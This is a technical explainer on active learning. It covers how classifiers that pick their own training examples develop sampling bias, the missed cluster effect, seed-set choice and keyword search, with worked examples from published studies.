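# How classifiers that choose their own training examples drift toward biased samples

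## Training sets chosen by the model being trained

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as news stories or medical scans, into a fixed set of classes. It usually learns from examples that people have already labelled with the right class. In active learning, the partly trained classifier selects unlabelled examples, an annotator labels them, and the classifier trains again on the enlarged set before selecting more. This can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. But because each selection depends on what the model has learned so far, the training set drifts away from the data the classifier will be used on. The difference between the distribution of the labelled set and that of the population is called sampling bias.

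The saving matters because labelling data takes far more work than collecting it. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) gives the example of ImageNet, whose roughly 15 million labelled images in 22,000 categories took 48,940 annotators in 167 countries more than two years. Other labels need experts. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) reports that marking every phoneme in one minute of recorded speech takes nearly seven hours, and that labelling mentions of genes and diseases in biomedical text usually requires biologists with doctorates.

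### The loop

Work begins with a pool, a large collection of unlabelled examples from which the model may choose. Most methods then follow a scheme that Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, sets out:

1. Draw a few examples from the pool at random and have an annotator label them. These are the seed set.
2. Train a classifier on the labels collected so far.
3. Score the remaining examples in the pool with a query rule, the procedure that decides which of them to label next.
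4. Send the top-scoring example, or a batch of them, to the annotator, and move it from the pool to the labelled set.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the budget runs out.

*Budget* here means the number of labels. *Cleaning the Pool* (2025) writes it as B = b + A·b, where b is the batch size and A is the number of rounds after the random first batch. With batches of 100 and nine such rounds, the budget is 1,000 labels, and the model helps choose 900 of them.

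Real projects modify the scheme. *Op-Fed* (2025), which used the loop to annotate transcripts of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, describes a good batch as a compromise between examples that are hard for the model and examples unlike those already labelled. *ALTO* (2026), a corpus of technology-facilitated gender-based violence in Arabic, French and Swahili, changed its query rule between rounds. A clustering algorithm picked the first 50 of its 954 Arabic texts for variety, so about one in twenty were chosen without a classifier. The rule then included a trained model's uncertainty, and it selected batches of 130 and 217 texts, followed by 557 more over the remaining rounds.

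A pool is one of several ways to supply examples. In a stream, examples arrive one at a time, and the model either selects each one for labelling or skips it. A model can also generate its own examples, but people may be unable to label them. Settles describes a 1992 experiment in which a neural network learning handwritten characters generated images that contained no recognisable symbol. A pool at least contains only real examples.

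### Scoring doubt

The most common query rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the examples the current model is least sure about. The name comes from Lewis and Gale's *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (1994). With two classes, the rule picks the examples to which the model assigns a probability closest to 0.5. With three or more classes, there are several ways to measure uncertainty, and they can select different examples.

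Suppose a model sorts news stories into sport, politics and business. It gives one story the probabilities 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and another 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Let p₁ be the largest probability for each story and p₂ the second largest.

| Score | Formula | Story 1 (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) | Story 2 (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) | Which story the rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 1 − p₁, highest wins | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie |
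| Margin | p₁ − p₂, lowest wins | 0.10 | 0.25 | Story 1 |
| Entropy | −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, highest wins | 1.36 bits | 1.50 bits | Story 2 |

The least confidence rule considers only the probability of the most likely class. Margin uses the gap between the two most likely classes and picks examples where the gap is small. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over all the classes. Settles suggests using margin or least confidence when the goal is to reduce misclassifications, and entropy when the goal is good probability estimates. Experiments comparing the three rules have had mixed results. With two classes, all three pick the example whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5.

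These scores share a weakness because they all depend on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. Lewis and Gale already listed underestimated uncertainty among the theoretical failings of relying on a single classifier. An example that the model confidently misclassifies gets a low score. If the model confidently misclassifies a whole group of examples, the rule may never select any of them, which is known as the missed cluster effect.

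Query-by-committee uses disagreement between classifiers as a measure of uncertainty. It trains several classifiers on the same labels and picks the example on which their votes split most evenly. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed the original version in 1992, with a committee of two classifiers drawn at random from the version space, the set of classifiers consistent with the labels seen so far. When the two disagree on an example, its label rules one of them out.

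BALD, short for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, applies the idea to a model that keeps a probability distribution over its own parameters. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, score an example x by

H[y | x, D] − E[H[y | x, θ]],

the entropy of the averaged prediction given the data D, minus the average entropy of the predictions under individual parameter settings θ. Take two equally plausible settings. If one gives an example a 99% chance of being positive and the other gives it 1%, the average is 50%, and the score is about 0.92 bits. If both settings say 50%, the score is zero. Plain uncertainty sampling cannot tell these cases apart, though a label would settle something only in the case where the settings disagree. Where they agree on 50%, the example may simply be a coin toss.

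### Why anyone accepts a biased sample

The classic argument for choosing examples concerns a threshold on a line. Each example is a number, labeled negative if it falls below an unknown threshold and positive otherwise. The data are separable, meaning that some classifier in the class being considered makes no mistakes. Dasgupta asks how many labels a learner needs to get its error rate down to ε. With random examples it needs about 1/ε, or about a million labels for an error rate of one in a million, because a random example seldom falls close enough to the threshold to narrow down its location.

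An active learner can collect a million unlabelled examples, sort them and query the label of the middle one. If the label is positive, the threshold lies to the left, and if it is negative, to the right. Either result settles the labels of half the examples, and the learner then queries the middle of the other half. Since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, about 20 labels are enough. In general, the number of labels needed grows like log(1/ε), compared with 1/ε for random sampling.

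Those 20 examples are very unrepresentative of the population, because the last ten all come from a stretch of the line that holds about a thousandth of the data. This bias does no harm here because the learner is built on the correct assumption that a single threshold separates the classes, so it can infer the labels it never requested.

Wang and Dughmi (2026) show in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* that the exponential saving can disappear as soon as the examples have two features and the classifier is a straight line. If n points lie along a convex curve, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. If exactly one point is positive, each "negative" answer eliminates only the point asked about, and the learner may have to ask about nearly all of them. Linear classifiers in two or more dimensions therefore lose the exponential saving in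 the worst case when the learner chooses from a pool, but Dasgupta describes a broad class of situations in which it survives.

A more common reason for choosing examples is that the class of interest is often rare. Lewis and Gale consider a class that makes up 1 in 1,000 members of the population and a budget of 500 labels. A random sample of that size has about a 61% chance of containing no member of the class, and a classifier can't learn to distinguish two classes from examples of only one. A useful training set has to over-represent the rare class, so some bias is intentional.

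Lewis and Gale tested uncertainty sampling on 319,463 Associated Press headlines, using ten categories that each covered less than half a percent of the headlines. Each run began with three positive examples and added four labels in each of 249 rounds, for a total of 999. They measured success by F1, which combines the share of category members found with the share of selected items that belong, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. For stories about Burma, 999 labels chosen by uncertainty gave an average F1 of 0.65, against 0.46 for a classifier trained on all 319,463 headlines. Random sampling mostly needed at least 100,000 examples to match uncertainty sampling with fewer than 1,000, and in some cases needed 500 times as many.

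The comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage. In six of the ten categories, the small chosen set beat the full training set, and Lewis and Gale took that as a sign that their training procedure handled large sets badly, probably by admitting too many words as features. The gap is also much smaller when both classes are common. In an example from Settles, a model learning to tell baseball posts from hockey posts reached 81% accuracy with 30 labeled examples it chose and 73% with 30 random ones.

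### What a random sample guarantees

To say what the bias puts at risk, one needs a few terms from statistical learning theory. The population is the distribution P from which examples and their labels come, and on which the classifier will eventually work. A loss function L puts a number on each prediction, for instance 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The risk of a classifier f is its average loss over the population:

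r = E[L(y, f(x))], with (x, y) drawn from P.

With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is the error rate. Nobody can compute it directly because nobody has labels for the whole population. The usual substitute is the average loss over the M available labelled examples.

*On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) states that, for a classifier fixed in advance, the average loss on a random sample of M labelled examples is an unbiased estimate of the true risk. This means that the estimates from many repeated samples average out to the true risk. The estimate also converges to the true risk as M grows. This convergence is the basis for consistency, the property that a learner approaches the best classifier in its class as labels accumulate. If the average loss converges to the risk for every classifier in the class, as it does for suitably limited classes, the learner can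 eventually approach the best one by choosing the classifier with the lowest average loss.

When a classifier chooses its own training examples, its average error on them no longer reliably estimates its risk, which is its average error on the population. Suppose 90% of the population is easy to classify and 10% is hard. Classifier A errs on 1% of the easy examples and 40% of the hard ones, so its risk is 4.9%. Classifier B errs on 5% and 30%, so its risk is 7.5%. If uncertainty sampling fills half of the labelled set with hard examples, A's average error on that set is 20.5% and B's is 17.5%. Training that minimizes average error therefore selects B, even though A is better on the population. Adding more labels in the same proportions makes this mistake more likely. Farquhar and colleagues point out that almost all active learning research still uses this unweighted average.

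The harm in this example depends on the trade-off between easy and hard cases. If the class also contained a classifier C that made no mistakes on either kind, C would have the lowest error under any mixture, just as the right threshold does on the line. Whether biased selection does harm therefore depends largely on whether the candidate classifiers include a correct one. David MacKay, who held that a Bayesian learner could disregard the selection bias, proposed several measures of how informative a new data point would be in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992). He conceded in the abstract that all of them assume a correct hypothesis space, "which may prove to be their main weakness".

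A random sample can still be unrepresentative by chance, and a small one can miss a rare class altogether. Even with random sampling, a classifier's score on its own training examples isn't trustworthy, because training has already fitted the classifier to them. Farquhar and colleagues call this overfitting bias and distinguish it from the statistical bias that comes from choosing examples. The usual way to avoid overfitting bias is to measure the risk on separate test data, which must also be a random sample. An annotator would like to know how good the classifier is in order to decide when to stop labeling, but Lewis and Gale wrote in 1994 that estimating this from a non-random sample would take new methods.

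### Wrong labels and unrepresentative pools

Sampling bias is easy to confuse with other defects of a training set. A population can be described by how often each kind of example x occurs, P(x), and which label goes with it, P(y | x). A query rule that looks only at the examples and at earlier labels distorts P(x) but leaves P(y | x) unchanged. *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) uses a formal set-up in which the seed set and the pool both come from the population and every label is drawn from P(y | x). Even then, the loop can select a skewed training set.

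Wrong labels are a separate problem from biased sampling because they distort P(y | x). Lewis and Gale assigned categories by matching strings in the newswire's keywords, so their "bonds" category included an obituary of the ornithologist James Bond and missed a story on savings bonds whose keyword was cut short. Random sampling would not have avoided these errors. Labelling errors still matter now that language models do some of the labelling, and *Next Generation Active Learning* (2026) tests whether several models together label more accurately than one. More accurate labels would not reduce the sampling bias, but the two problems may make each other worse, since examples that are hard for the classifier are plausibly also hard for the annotator.

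The pool can also misrepresent the population before the loop starts. The headlines in Lewis and Gale's experiment ran from 1988 to early 1993, so no query rule could supply later examples to a classifier meant to sort today's news. Labelling the whole pool would remove the bias that comes from choosing examples, but it would not fill this gap, and comparing the labelled set with the pool would not reveal it.

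## How the loop comes to ignore part of the data

Even when the pool matches the population exactly, the loop can leave a whole group of examples out of the training set. Suppose an archivist wants a classifier that finds news stories about strikes. The seed set contains stories about strikes at car plants and coal mines and a few health stories unrelated to strikes, but none about doctors' strikes. The first classifier learns to treat "plant" and "miners" as evidence of a strike and "hospital" and "patients" as evidence against one. It might give a typical story about a doctors' strike a 2% chance of being about a strike.

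Uncertainty sampling picks stories with probabilities near 50%, so it skips the ones about doctors. The archivist never sees those stories and can't correct the classifier's mistake about them. The next classifier trains on more stories about plants and mines, but none of the new labels correct what the first one learned about hospitals, so the mistake persists through every round.

### Confidence without data

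A classifier can be confident about examples unlike any it was trained on. Logistic regression, a standard method for two classes, multiplies each feature of an example by a weight, adds up the results to get a score s, and turns the score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of 0 gives 50%, a score of −2 gives 12%, and a score of −5 gives 0.7%. The formula doesn't account for how many labelled examples resemble the one being scored. A group that lies far from the boundary on the wrong side therefore gets an extreme probability even if none of its members were in the training data, and uncertainty sampling then ranks the group last for labelling.

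Uncertainty scores are even less reliable when the labelled set is small, because scarce training data makes the model's probability estimates inaccurate (*PromptAL*, 2025). The loop therefore relies most on the model's confidence in the early rounds, when that confidence is least reliable.

*On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning* (Tomanek, Laws and colleagues, 2009) describes the problem as one of exploration and exploitation. Uncertainty sampling exploits the current decision boundary by examining the region around it in detail, but it explores almost nowhere else. If the seed set is the only exploration, a group missing from it may stay missing from the training data.

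Random sampling offers some protection against missing a group. A group that makes up 1% of the population has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among 300 random examples. No such chance can be calculated for a rule that always selects the top-ranked examples. As long as enough doubtful examples remain elsewhere, the rule never selects an example that the classifier confidently misclassifies, and a bigger labeling budget only adds examples from regions already being sampled.

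### Four groups on a line

Dasgupta shows how bad this can get with a case used earlier in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008). The examples are again numbers on a line, and the classifier is again a threshold with negatives to its left. But the examples now fall into four separate groups, and every threshold makes some mistakes.

The table lists the groups from left to right, with the share of the population that each of two thresholds gets wrong.

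| Group | Share | True labels | Threshold in the middle of the mixed group | Threshold just right of the far-left group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 45% | Negative | 0% | 0% |
| Overlooked | 5% | Positive | 5% | 0% |
| Mixed | 5% | Left half negative, right half positive | 0% | 2.5% |
| Far right | 45% | Positive | 0% | 0% |
| Total error | | | **5%** | **2.5%** |

The two outer groups hold 90% of the population, so a seed set of five random examples has a 59% chance of coming entirely from them. If it does, and both groups are represented, any threshold in the wide space between them fits the seed labels perfectly. If the learner picks a threshold near the middle, it falls inside the mixed group. The nearest unlabelled example is then also in the mixed group, and so is each one after it, indefinitely.

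The labels that come back only help locate the point in the mixed group where negatives change to positives, and the threshold converges there. It then classifies the mixed group perfectly but gets the whole overlooked group wrong, for an error of 5%. The better threshold misclassifies the negative half of the mixed group but makes half as many mistakes overall.

More labels don't help, partly because none come from the overlooked group and partly because the labels from the mixed group make the better threshold look worse. After 500 queries in the mixed group, if about half the answers are negative, the better threshold makes about 250 mistakes on the labelled set, while the worse one makes almost none. One or two labels from the overlooked group would be too few to change that. Small adjustments don't help either, because moving the threshold left from where it settled raises the true error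 from 5% to 7.5% before the error falls to 2.5% on the far side of the overlooked group.

Dasgupta and Langford (2009) conclude in *A tutorial on active learning* that the learner in this example is not statistically consistent. This conclusion assumes an unlimited supply of examples. In a pool of 10,000, the mixed group holds about 500, and once the annotator has labelled them all, the rule has to select examples from other groups. Even if it moved straight to the overlooked group, it would need more than 250 labels from there before the better threshold had the lower error on the labelled set, for a total of over 750 queries. In a random sample of 750, the better threshold would nearly always have the lower error, because the sample would contain about 38 examples from the overlooked group and only about 19 from the negative half of the mixed group.

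The example is contrived, and a single threshold may be the wrong kind of classifier for these data. A classifier with three boundaries could label all four groups correctly, but it could also settle on the same single threshold if the seed set came from the outer groups, because those labels give no evidence for a boundary around the overlooked group. It would correct the error much more easily, though, since one or two labels from that group may be enough to produce the missing boundary. Another fix keeps the single threshold but changes how the learner measures uncertainty. Dasgupta notes that a learner doesn't overlook the group if it considers every threshold not yet ruled out, rather than just one.

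Dasgupta expects the problem to be worse when examples have many features, because there are more places where such a group can go unnoticed. Text has thousands of features, one for each word in the simplest models, and the problem first got its name in text classification.

### Missed clusters in the Reuters news

According to *DEUCE* (2025), Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen were the first to recognise the missed cluster effect, in *Performance thresholding in practical text classification* (2006). A cluster is a group of similar examples, such as the stories about doctors' strikes. A class often consists of several clusters, and the loop can miss any of them.

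In a follow-up paper, *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints*, the same three researchers (Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen) measured the effect on a large corpus of Reuters news stories. After 100 rounds of active learning, about a third of the relevant documents, those in the category being sought, were in missed clusters. The paper also shows how missing these documents affects the finished classifier.

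The follow-up used 400,001 stories, split at random into a pool and an evaluation set, and 43 categories with prevalences from 0.004% to 47%. Each run began with five relevant and five irrelevant stories and continued for 200 rounds of uncertainty sampling with a linear classifier. The two measures were precision, the share of stories the classifier assigns to the category that belong there, and recall, the share of the category's stories that the classifier finds.

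In many of the rarer categories, precision was high and recall was poor. One classifier had 84% precision and 23% recall, and another had 100% precision and 6% recall. In the three largest categories, which each cover 30% to 47% of the corpus, recall ranged from 77% to 86%. The effect is easy to overlook in practice because an archivist who checks the stories the classifier selects will find nearly all of them correct, since it is accurate on the clusters it has learned. The relevant stories it misses are among those it rejects, which few people read.

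Velipasaoglu and colleagues treat low recall as a warning sign that clusters are missing. It isn't proof, since a classifier with only a few dozen relevant examples may just be conservative. They look more closely at one category, coded GVIO. A classifier trained on all the labelled stories found 77% of that category, while one trained through 200 rounds of uncertainty sampling found only 54%. Some of this gap must come from the difference in the amount of training data. But they also searched the unlabelled stories after 50 rounds, using words that were unusually common in the labelled set. Matching stories were about 15 times as likely to be relevant as stories in the unlabelled pool overall, and the classifier had rejected most of the relevant matches. A crude word search could therefore find many relevant stories while the query rule was choosing stories from elsewhere in the pool.

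### Escaping by accident

A loop that ignores part of the data sometimes recovers. Suppose a classifier is learning to recognise science posts from online discussion groups, and its seed set contains posts about medicine and space but none about cryptography. Cryptography posts plausibly share more words with posts about computers and politics than with posts about medicine or space, so the classifier classifies them as non-science. It may continue to do so until the loop happens to query one late in the run.

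Such an escape helps only if the user is still labelling when the lucky query comes up. Someone who stopped earlier would have a science classifier that rejects cryptography, and might not know it. Silcock and Löwe (2026) note in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* that in 2011 Josh Attenberg and Foster Provost observed missed clusters within a rare class and warned that overall scores hide them.

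Tomanek and colleagues recorded a real escape in enough detail to explain it. Their task was named entity recognition, in which a model marks the words that name a certain kind of thing. They studied missed classes rather than missed clusters because researchers usually know the classes in a corpus but seldom know all the clusters. To make the failure likely, they combined biomedical sentences that mention cancers with newswire sentences that mention persons. Words naming cancers outnumbered words naming persons by more than nine to one, and no sentence contained both.

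In the run they describe in most detail, the seed set was 20 sentences that mentioned neither cancers nor persons. Each round, the loop picked the 200 individual words with the smallest margins. It soon found the cancers, but it ignored persons for more than 4,000 words, or over 20 rounds. During that time the average margin on words naming persons stayed high, so the model was, in the researchers' phrase, "overconfident but wrong". They assume that it treated these words as ordinary text. If the run had stopped during those rounds, it would have produced a fairly good cancer recogniser that had learned nothing about persons.

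Then the model occasionally mistook a person's name for a cancer term it was unsure about, so the rule picked the name. The correct label made the model less confident about similar names, and the rule picked more of them. The same feedback that had kept the class out of the training data now added it quickly, and performance on persons rose steeply.

According to Tomanek and colleagues, three circumstances make this kind of accident more likely. One is that the missing class is rare. The seed set in that run lacked cancers as well as persons, but the loop quickly made up for the missing cancers, probably because there were far more of them to find. In a very unbalanced pool, the loop may never come across the rare class by chance.

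A group is also more likely to be selected if it resembles examples the model is already uncertain about. A doctors' strike story that mentions a union and a picket line might get a probability of 40% instead of 2%, and a query rule that selects uncertain examples can then pick it. A group that looks nothing like the known examples of its class, and a lot like the other class, can't be selected this way. The missed cluster effect is therefore worst for the members of a class that are least like the rest, which are also the ones an annotator is least likely to think of searching for.

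The third circumstance is that the rare class appears in the same sentences as a common one. When the loop picks whole sentences, the annotator labels every word in them, including words the model could already classify with confidence. Tomanek and colleagues tested this on biomedical text, with genes and proteins as the common class and genetic variations as the rare one. About 26% of the sentences that mentioned a gene or protein also mentioned a variation. Starting from a seed set with no variations, the loop that picked single words again learned the rare class late. The loop that picked sentences was hardly affected, because some of the sentences chosen for a gene name the model was uncertain about also contained variations.

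Picking whole sentences helps in this way only when the classes appear together. In the artificial corpus, where they never did, persons went undiscovered for almost 30,000 words. Picking sentences also requires more labels, since they include many words that the model already classifies reliably. On a third corpus, in which persons and organisations were about equally common, the delays were shorter even with single words. Tomanek and colleagues suggest that balance and similarity between the classes may explain this, but say that the exact reasons are hard to isolate in natural text.

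These experiments used simple models with hand-designed features. A modern language model can sometimes recognise the missing group from its general knowledge of language. Silcock and Löwe fine-tuned such a model, starting from seed sets that deliberately omitted some groups. On news articles, nearly every query rule recovered the omitted group. On hate speech, however, the final classifier recognised 2% of the omitted groups' comments after uncertainty sampling and 17% after random sampling.

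### Tunnel vision without doubt

A loop can develop the same blind spot when its query rule does not favour uncertain cases. *Selective Harvesting over Networks* (Murai, Rennó and colleagues, 2017) studies searches for people or documents with some trait in an initially unknown network. Each query reveals whether a member of the network has the trait and who its neighbours are, and the searcher may next query only neighbours of members already queried. The goal is to find as many members with the trait as possible, so the classifier picks the candidates most likely to have it and trains on the results.

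Murai and colleagues call the outcome the tunnel vision effect. A searcher that pursues likely targets and an annotator who uses uncertainty sampling collect quite different examples, but both leave out anything the model confidently classifies as a non-target. The searcher is arguably worse off, because it cannot draw a random sample from an unmapped network.

In a network of scientific papers linked by co-citation, Murai and colleagues found that rotating among five simple classifiers, some of them poor, located more targets than using any one of them throughout. As the search went on, the best existing search method for that network also fell behind the rotation. If classifier quality were all that mattered, including poor classifiers should have lowered the yield. The researchers attribute the gain partly to more varied training data. But in a network, each query also determines which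 candidates become available next, and they found that the rotation widened that choice too. The result therefore overstates how much more varied training data alone would help in an ordinary pool.

### What the labelled set has too much of

When the loop misses a group, it mostly requests labels for cases near the boundary instead. In Dasgupta's example, after ten seed labels and 500 queries, 98% of the learner's labelled set comes from a group that makes up 5% of the population. The same crowding can occur in less artificial data. In an experiment in *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (2022), the loop started with labels for about 0.2% of the training data. Its queries then concentrated in small regions of the feature space, and one class received a disproportionate share of them.

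Crowding and omission bias accuracy estimates from the labelled set in opposite directions. *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime* (2019) describes a sample made up mostly of difficult cases, on which a classifier looks much less accurate than it is because the easy cases that make up most of the population are nearly absent. Missing a group makes the classifier look more accurate than it is, because the labelled set contains none of its mistakes on that group. A loop can do both at once, and the two errors may not cancel out.

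Near-duplicates also waste labels, because uncertainty sampling scores each example separately and gives almost identical examples almost identical scores. Suppose a news agency has issued 40 slightly different versions of one story, and the model gives each a probability between 49% and 51%. A batch of 100 may then contain all 40, although labeling one would have let the model classify most of the others. Retraining after every label largely avoids this, because the first label shifts the scores of the other 39. But annotators usually work in batches so they don't have to wait for the model after every example.

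The loop also selects outliers, examples that resemble little else in the pool. A page of garbled text contains no words for which a logistic regression has learned a weight, so its score is the model's constant term. That term may well be close to zero when the labelled set is about half positive, in which case the page gets a probability near 50% and goes to the top of the labelling queue. Its label carries almost no information about any other page, though a few such labels may not do real harm.

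Garbled pages and stories about doctors' strikes are both unfamiliar to the archivist's classifier. A garbled page has none of the features the classifier has learned, so the classifier is uncertain about it and the loop selects it for labelling. The loop skips a strike story because it has many familiar features that point to the wrong class, which makes the classifier confident in a wrong answer.

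## Choosing the first labelled examples

The archivist's classifier missed doctors' strikes because the seed set contained none, and every later query depended on a classifier trained on that set. The seed set is the only part of the training data that the classifier doesn't help choose. An annotator can build it by labelling a random sample, searching for examples of the class, or using a pretrained model to pick a varied set to label.

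### The chance of missing a group

Suppose a group makes up a share p of the pool. A random example falls outside the group with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws all fall outside it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a group makes up 5% of the data, the chance that a randomly chosen seed set contains no examples of it is 60% with ten examples, 8% with 50 and 1% with 90. Rarer groups need much larger seed sets.

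| Random examples in the seed set | Chance of missing a 5% group | Chance of missing a 1% group | Chance of missing a 0.1% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 90 | 1% | 40% | 91% |
| 500 | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 37% |
| 5,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.7% |

Reducing the chance of missing a group to 1% takes about 4.6/p random examples, where p is the group's share of the pool. That is 90 for the 5% group, 459 for the 1% group and about 4,600 for the 0.1% group. An annotator usually doesn't know p, especially for a group nobody has thought of, but can start from the number of labels and solve for p instead. With 200 random labels, any particular group that makes up more than 2.3% of the pool has less than a 1% chance of being absent from the sample.

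That holds for each group separately, and a class may contain many groups. If a pool has ten groups of 5% each, 50 random examples miss at least one of them 57% of the time. A single example from a group may also be too little to learn from. The expected number from a group is np, so the 50 examples contain an average of 2.5 from each group.

This arithmetic probably explains a result in *A Simple Baseline for Low-Budget Active Learning* (2021). On the ImageNet benchmark, which has 1,000 categories, query rules that started from a random 0.08% of the images sometimes did worse than random sampling. A seed of that size is roughly 1,000 images, or one per category on average, so it should miss more than a third of the categories. With a random seed of 2%, or about 26 images per category, all three query rules tested did better.

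### Recovering from a bad seed

Tomanek and colleagues ran the loop many times, including the run that ignored persons for more than 4,000 words, to test how much the seed still matters once the loop is running. They drew ten seed sets of each of four kinds, with 20 sentences per set. One kind was a random sample, one mentioned the common class but not the rare one, one mentioned neither, and one had many mentions of the rare class.

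In the artificial corpus, where persons are the rare class, the loop that picked whole sentences learned to recognize persons more slowly than random selection did, unless its seed set was full of persons. Random seed sets didn't prevent this. About 7% of the sentences mention a person, so 20 random sentences have a 23% chance of mentioning none, and about two of the ten random seed sets would typically mention none.

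When the loop picked single words, it beat random selection whichever kind of seed it started from. Random selection is easy to beat here because fewer than 1% of the words in the corpus belong to a person's name. Seeds with many personal names still led to significantly better results than the others. The seed made little difference to how well the loop learned to recognise cancers, which are common enough to appear with any seed.

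The seed mattered much less in the biomedical corpus when the loop picked whole sentences, because many sentences chosen for a doubtful gene name also mention a genetic variation. About a quarter of the gene and protein sentences mention one, so a batch of 20 typical sentences would contain about five with a variation and have only a 0.2% chance of containing none. Each batch therefore adds examples of variations, as a new seed would, even though the query rule doesn't select for them.

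The comparison between words and sentences is confounded by a difference in models. Tomanek and colleagues used logistic regression for single words and, for whole sentences, a conditional random field, which labels all the words of a sentence jointly. But the sentence-picking loop also overlooked persons for a long time in the artificial corpus, so the conditional random field alone doesn't prevent the problem. The benefit of selecting whole sentences doesn't carry over to the archivist, who gives each story a single label, but it might to annotators who mark every topic in each story they read.

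### Searching for a rare class

Choosing the first examples at random requires too much labelling when the class is rare. Silcock and Löwe point out that if 1% of examples belong to the class, labelling 1,000 random examples yields about ten members. People therefore usually find their first examples with a keyword search, and the keywords they choose determine which members they find.

Silcock and Löwe give the example of someone looking for news stories about contraception. The phrase "the pill" has too many other meanings to work as a search term. Stories that use "birth control", which looks precise, lean heavily towards Catholic views. A classifier that starts from these stories may learn to recognise the Catholic debate and give low scores to stories about prescriptions or prices, for example. The person choosing the keyword would not have intended this bias and would have had trouble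 predicting it.

A larger seed set doesn't fix this, because a group whose members never use the search term will be missing however many results the annotator labels. The annotator can't correct the gap directly either without knowing what is missing. Silcock and Löwe tested eight query rules from deliberately biased seeds and found that whether the loop corrects the gap later depends on the task and the rule.

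A search can also distort the examples outside the class. Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020), in *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, studied a dataset of Quora question pairs labelled as duplicates or non-duplicates. Its creators chose the non-duplicates using heuristics such as looking for questions on similar topics. The best classifier trained on the data reached an F1 score of 80% on test pairs collected in the same way.

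Mussmann and colleagues then tested the classifiers on all possible pairs of test questions, of which about 1 in 190,000 is a duplicate. At a recall of 20%, no classifier had a precision above 3.5%. One of them confidently matched "How do I overcome seasonal affective disorder?" with "How do I solve puberty problem?" The training data contained every known duplicate among the training questions but lacked pairs of unrelated questions, so the classifiers never learned to reject such pairs.

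Using random non-members repairs much of this damage. When Mussmann and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on randomly drawn duplicates and non-duplicates, its average precision (precision averaged over the levels of recall) rose from 2.4% to 16.4%. Random non-members also take almost no effort to find when the class is rare enough, because almost any random example is one. *FunnelAL* (2026), a method for classes with prevalences as low as 0.006%, starts from one member and one non-member, and the non-member can be any random example. The member has to be found another way, such as from an outside source.

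### When searching is worth the price

People who find the seed set by searching could keep searching for later examples too. Attenberg and Provost (2009), in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, call this guided learning. People look for examples of each class in a chosen proportion, instead of labelling examples that a model has picked. Attenberg and Provost developed the idea at AdSafe Media, a company that rated web pages for advertisers. Objectionable pages could be as rare as one in 10 million.

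One experiment tested how rarity affects random sampling, uncertainty sampling, and guided learning with equal numbers of examples from both classes. It used a collection of web pages about science and other topics, with science pages removed until the other pages outnumbered them by ratios from 5:1 to 10,000:1. The measure was AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a random science page a higher score than a random page on another topic.

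Random sampling and uncertainty sampling both got worse as science pages became rarer. At 10,000:1, neither reliably found even one science page in 10,000 labels. This is expected for random sampling, since the formula gives a 37% chance of drawing none. Uncertainty sampling has little information to use at that ratio, because a classifier trained on no examples of a class can't identify which examples might belong to it. Guided learning did far better across six high-skew datasets, even though it did not target difficult or informative examples.

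The experiment probably makes guided learning look better than it would with real searchers, because the simulation drew members of the class at random and so had none of the bias that a keyword like "birth control" introduces. Attenberg and Provost acknowledge this, and note that real searchers might also do better than random if they found especially informative examples. The experiment probably also puts guided learning at a disadvantage, because removing science pages left few for it to find, whereas even a rare topic has many pages on the open web.

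Whether searching for examples is worthwhile depends on its price relative to labelling. Attenberg and Provost set the price of a label at 1 and varied the price of a searched example from 0.5 to 16. On a set of online discussion posts with about 80 other posts for every science post, guided learning, which uses searched examples, and uncertainty sampling gave about equal value when a searched example cost eight times as much as a label. In their own work, they could buy several hundred pages from a rare class at about double the price of labelling a page, well below that threshold. The price of searching probably rises as the easy examples run out, and the threshold would differ for other data.

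Combining search with uncertainty sampling worked better than either alone at the break-even price. The hybrid method starts with search, tracks how much each unit of spending improves accuracy, and switches to uncertainty sampling when the improvement drops below a set level. On the discussion posts, it switched after spending about as much as 2,000 labels would cost, and performance then rose sharply. Searching had supplied varied examples of the class, and uncertainty sampling could then refine the boundary around them.

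Searching can also help later, when the classifier stops improving. On the same posts, uncertainty sampling improved quickly and then plateaued. Attenberg and Provost tracked each science post's position in the classifier's ranking and found groups that barely moved until the plateau ended. A few hadn't moved even when the AUC looked very good. They suggest steering searchers away from examples the model already recognises and towards unexplored parts of the class.

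Mussmann and colleagues offer the strongest evidence against searching longer than necessary. They started uncertainty sampling from the 2,048 question pairs that a pretrained language model placed closest together, and reached an average precision of 32.5% after 232,100 labels. A training set with every known duplicate and an equal number of random non-duplicates reached 22.2%, even though no real search could find every duplicate. Uncertainty sampling did better because it chose more useful non-duplicates.

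I wouldn't read this as a refutation of Attenberg and Provost, though.

The two studies differ in how easily a pretrained model can find the first members of the target class. Duplicate questions resemble each other almost by definition, so a similarity search finds many of them at once, but there is no such shortcut for finding hate speech.

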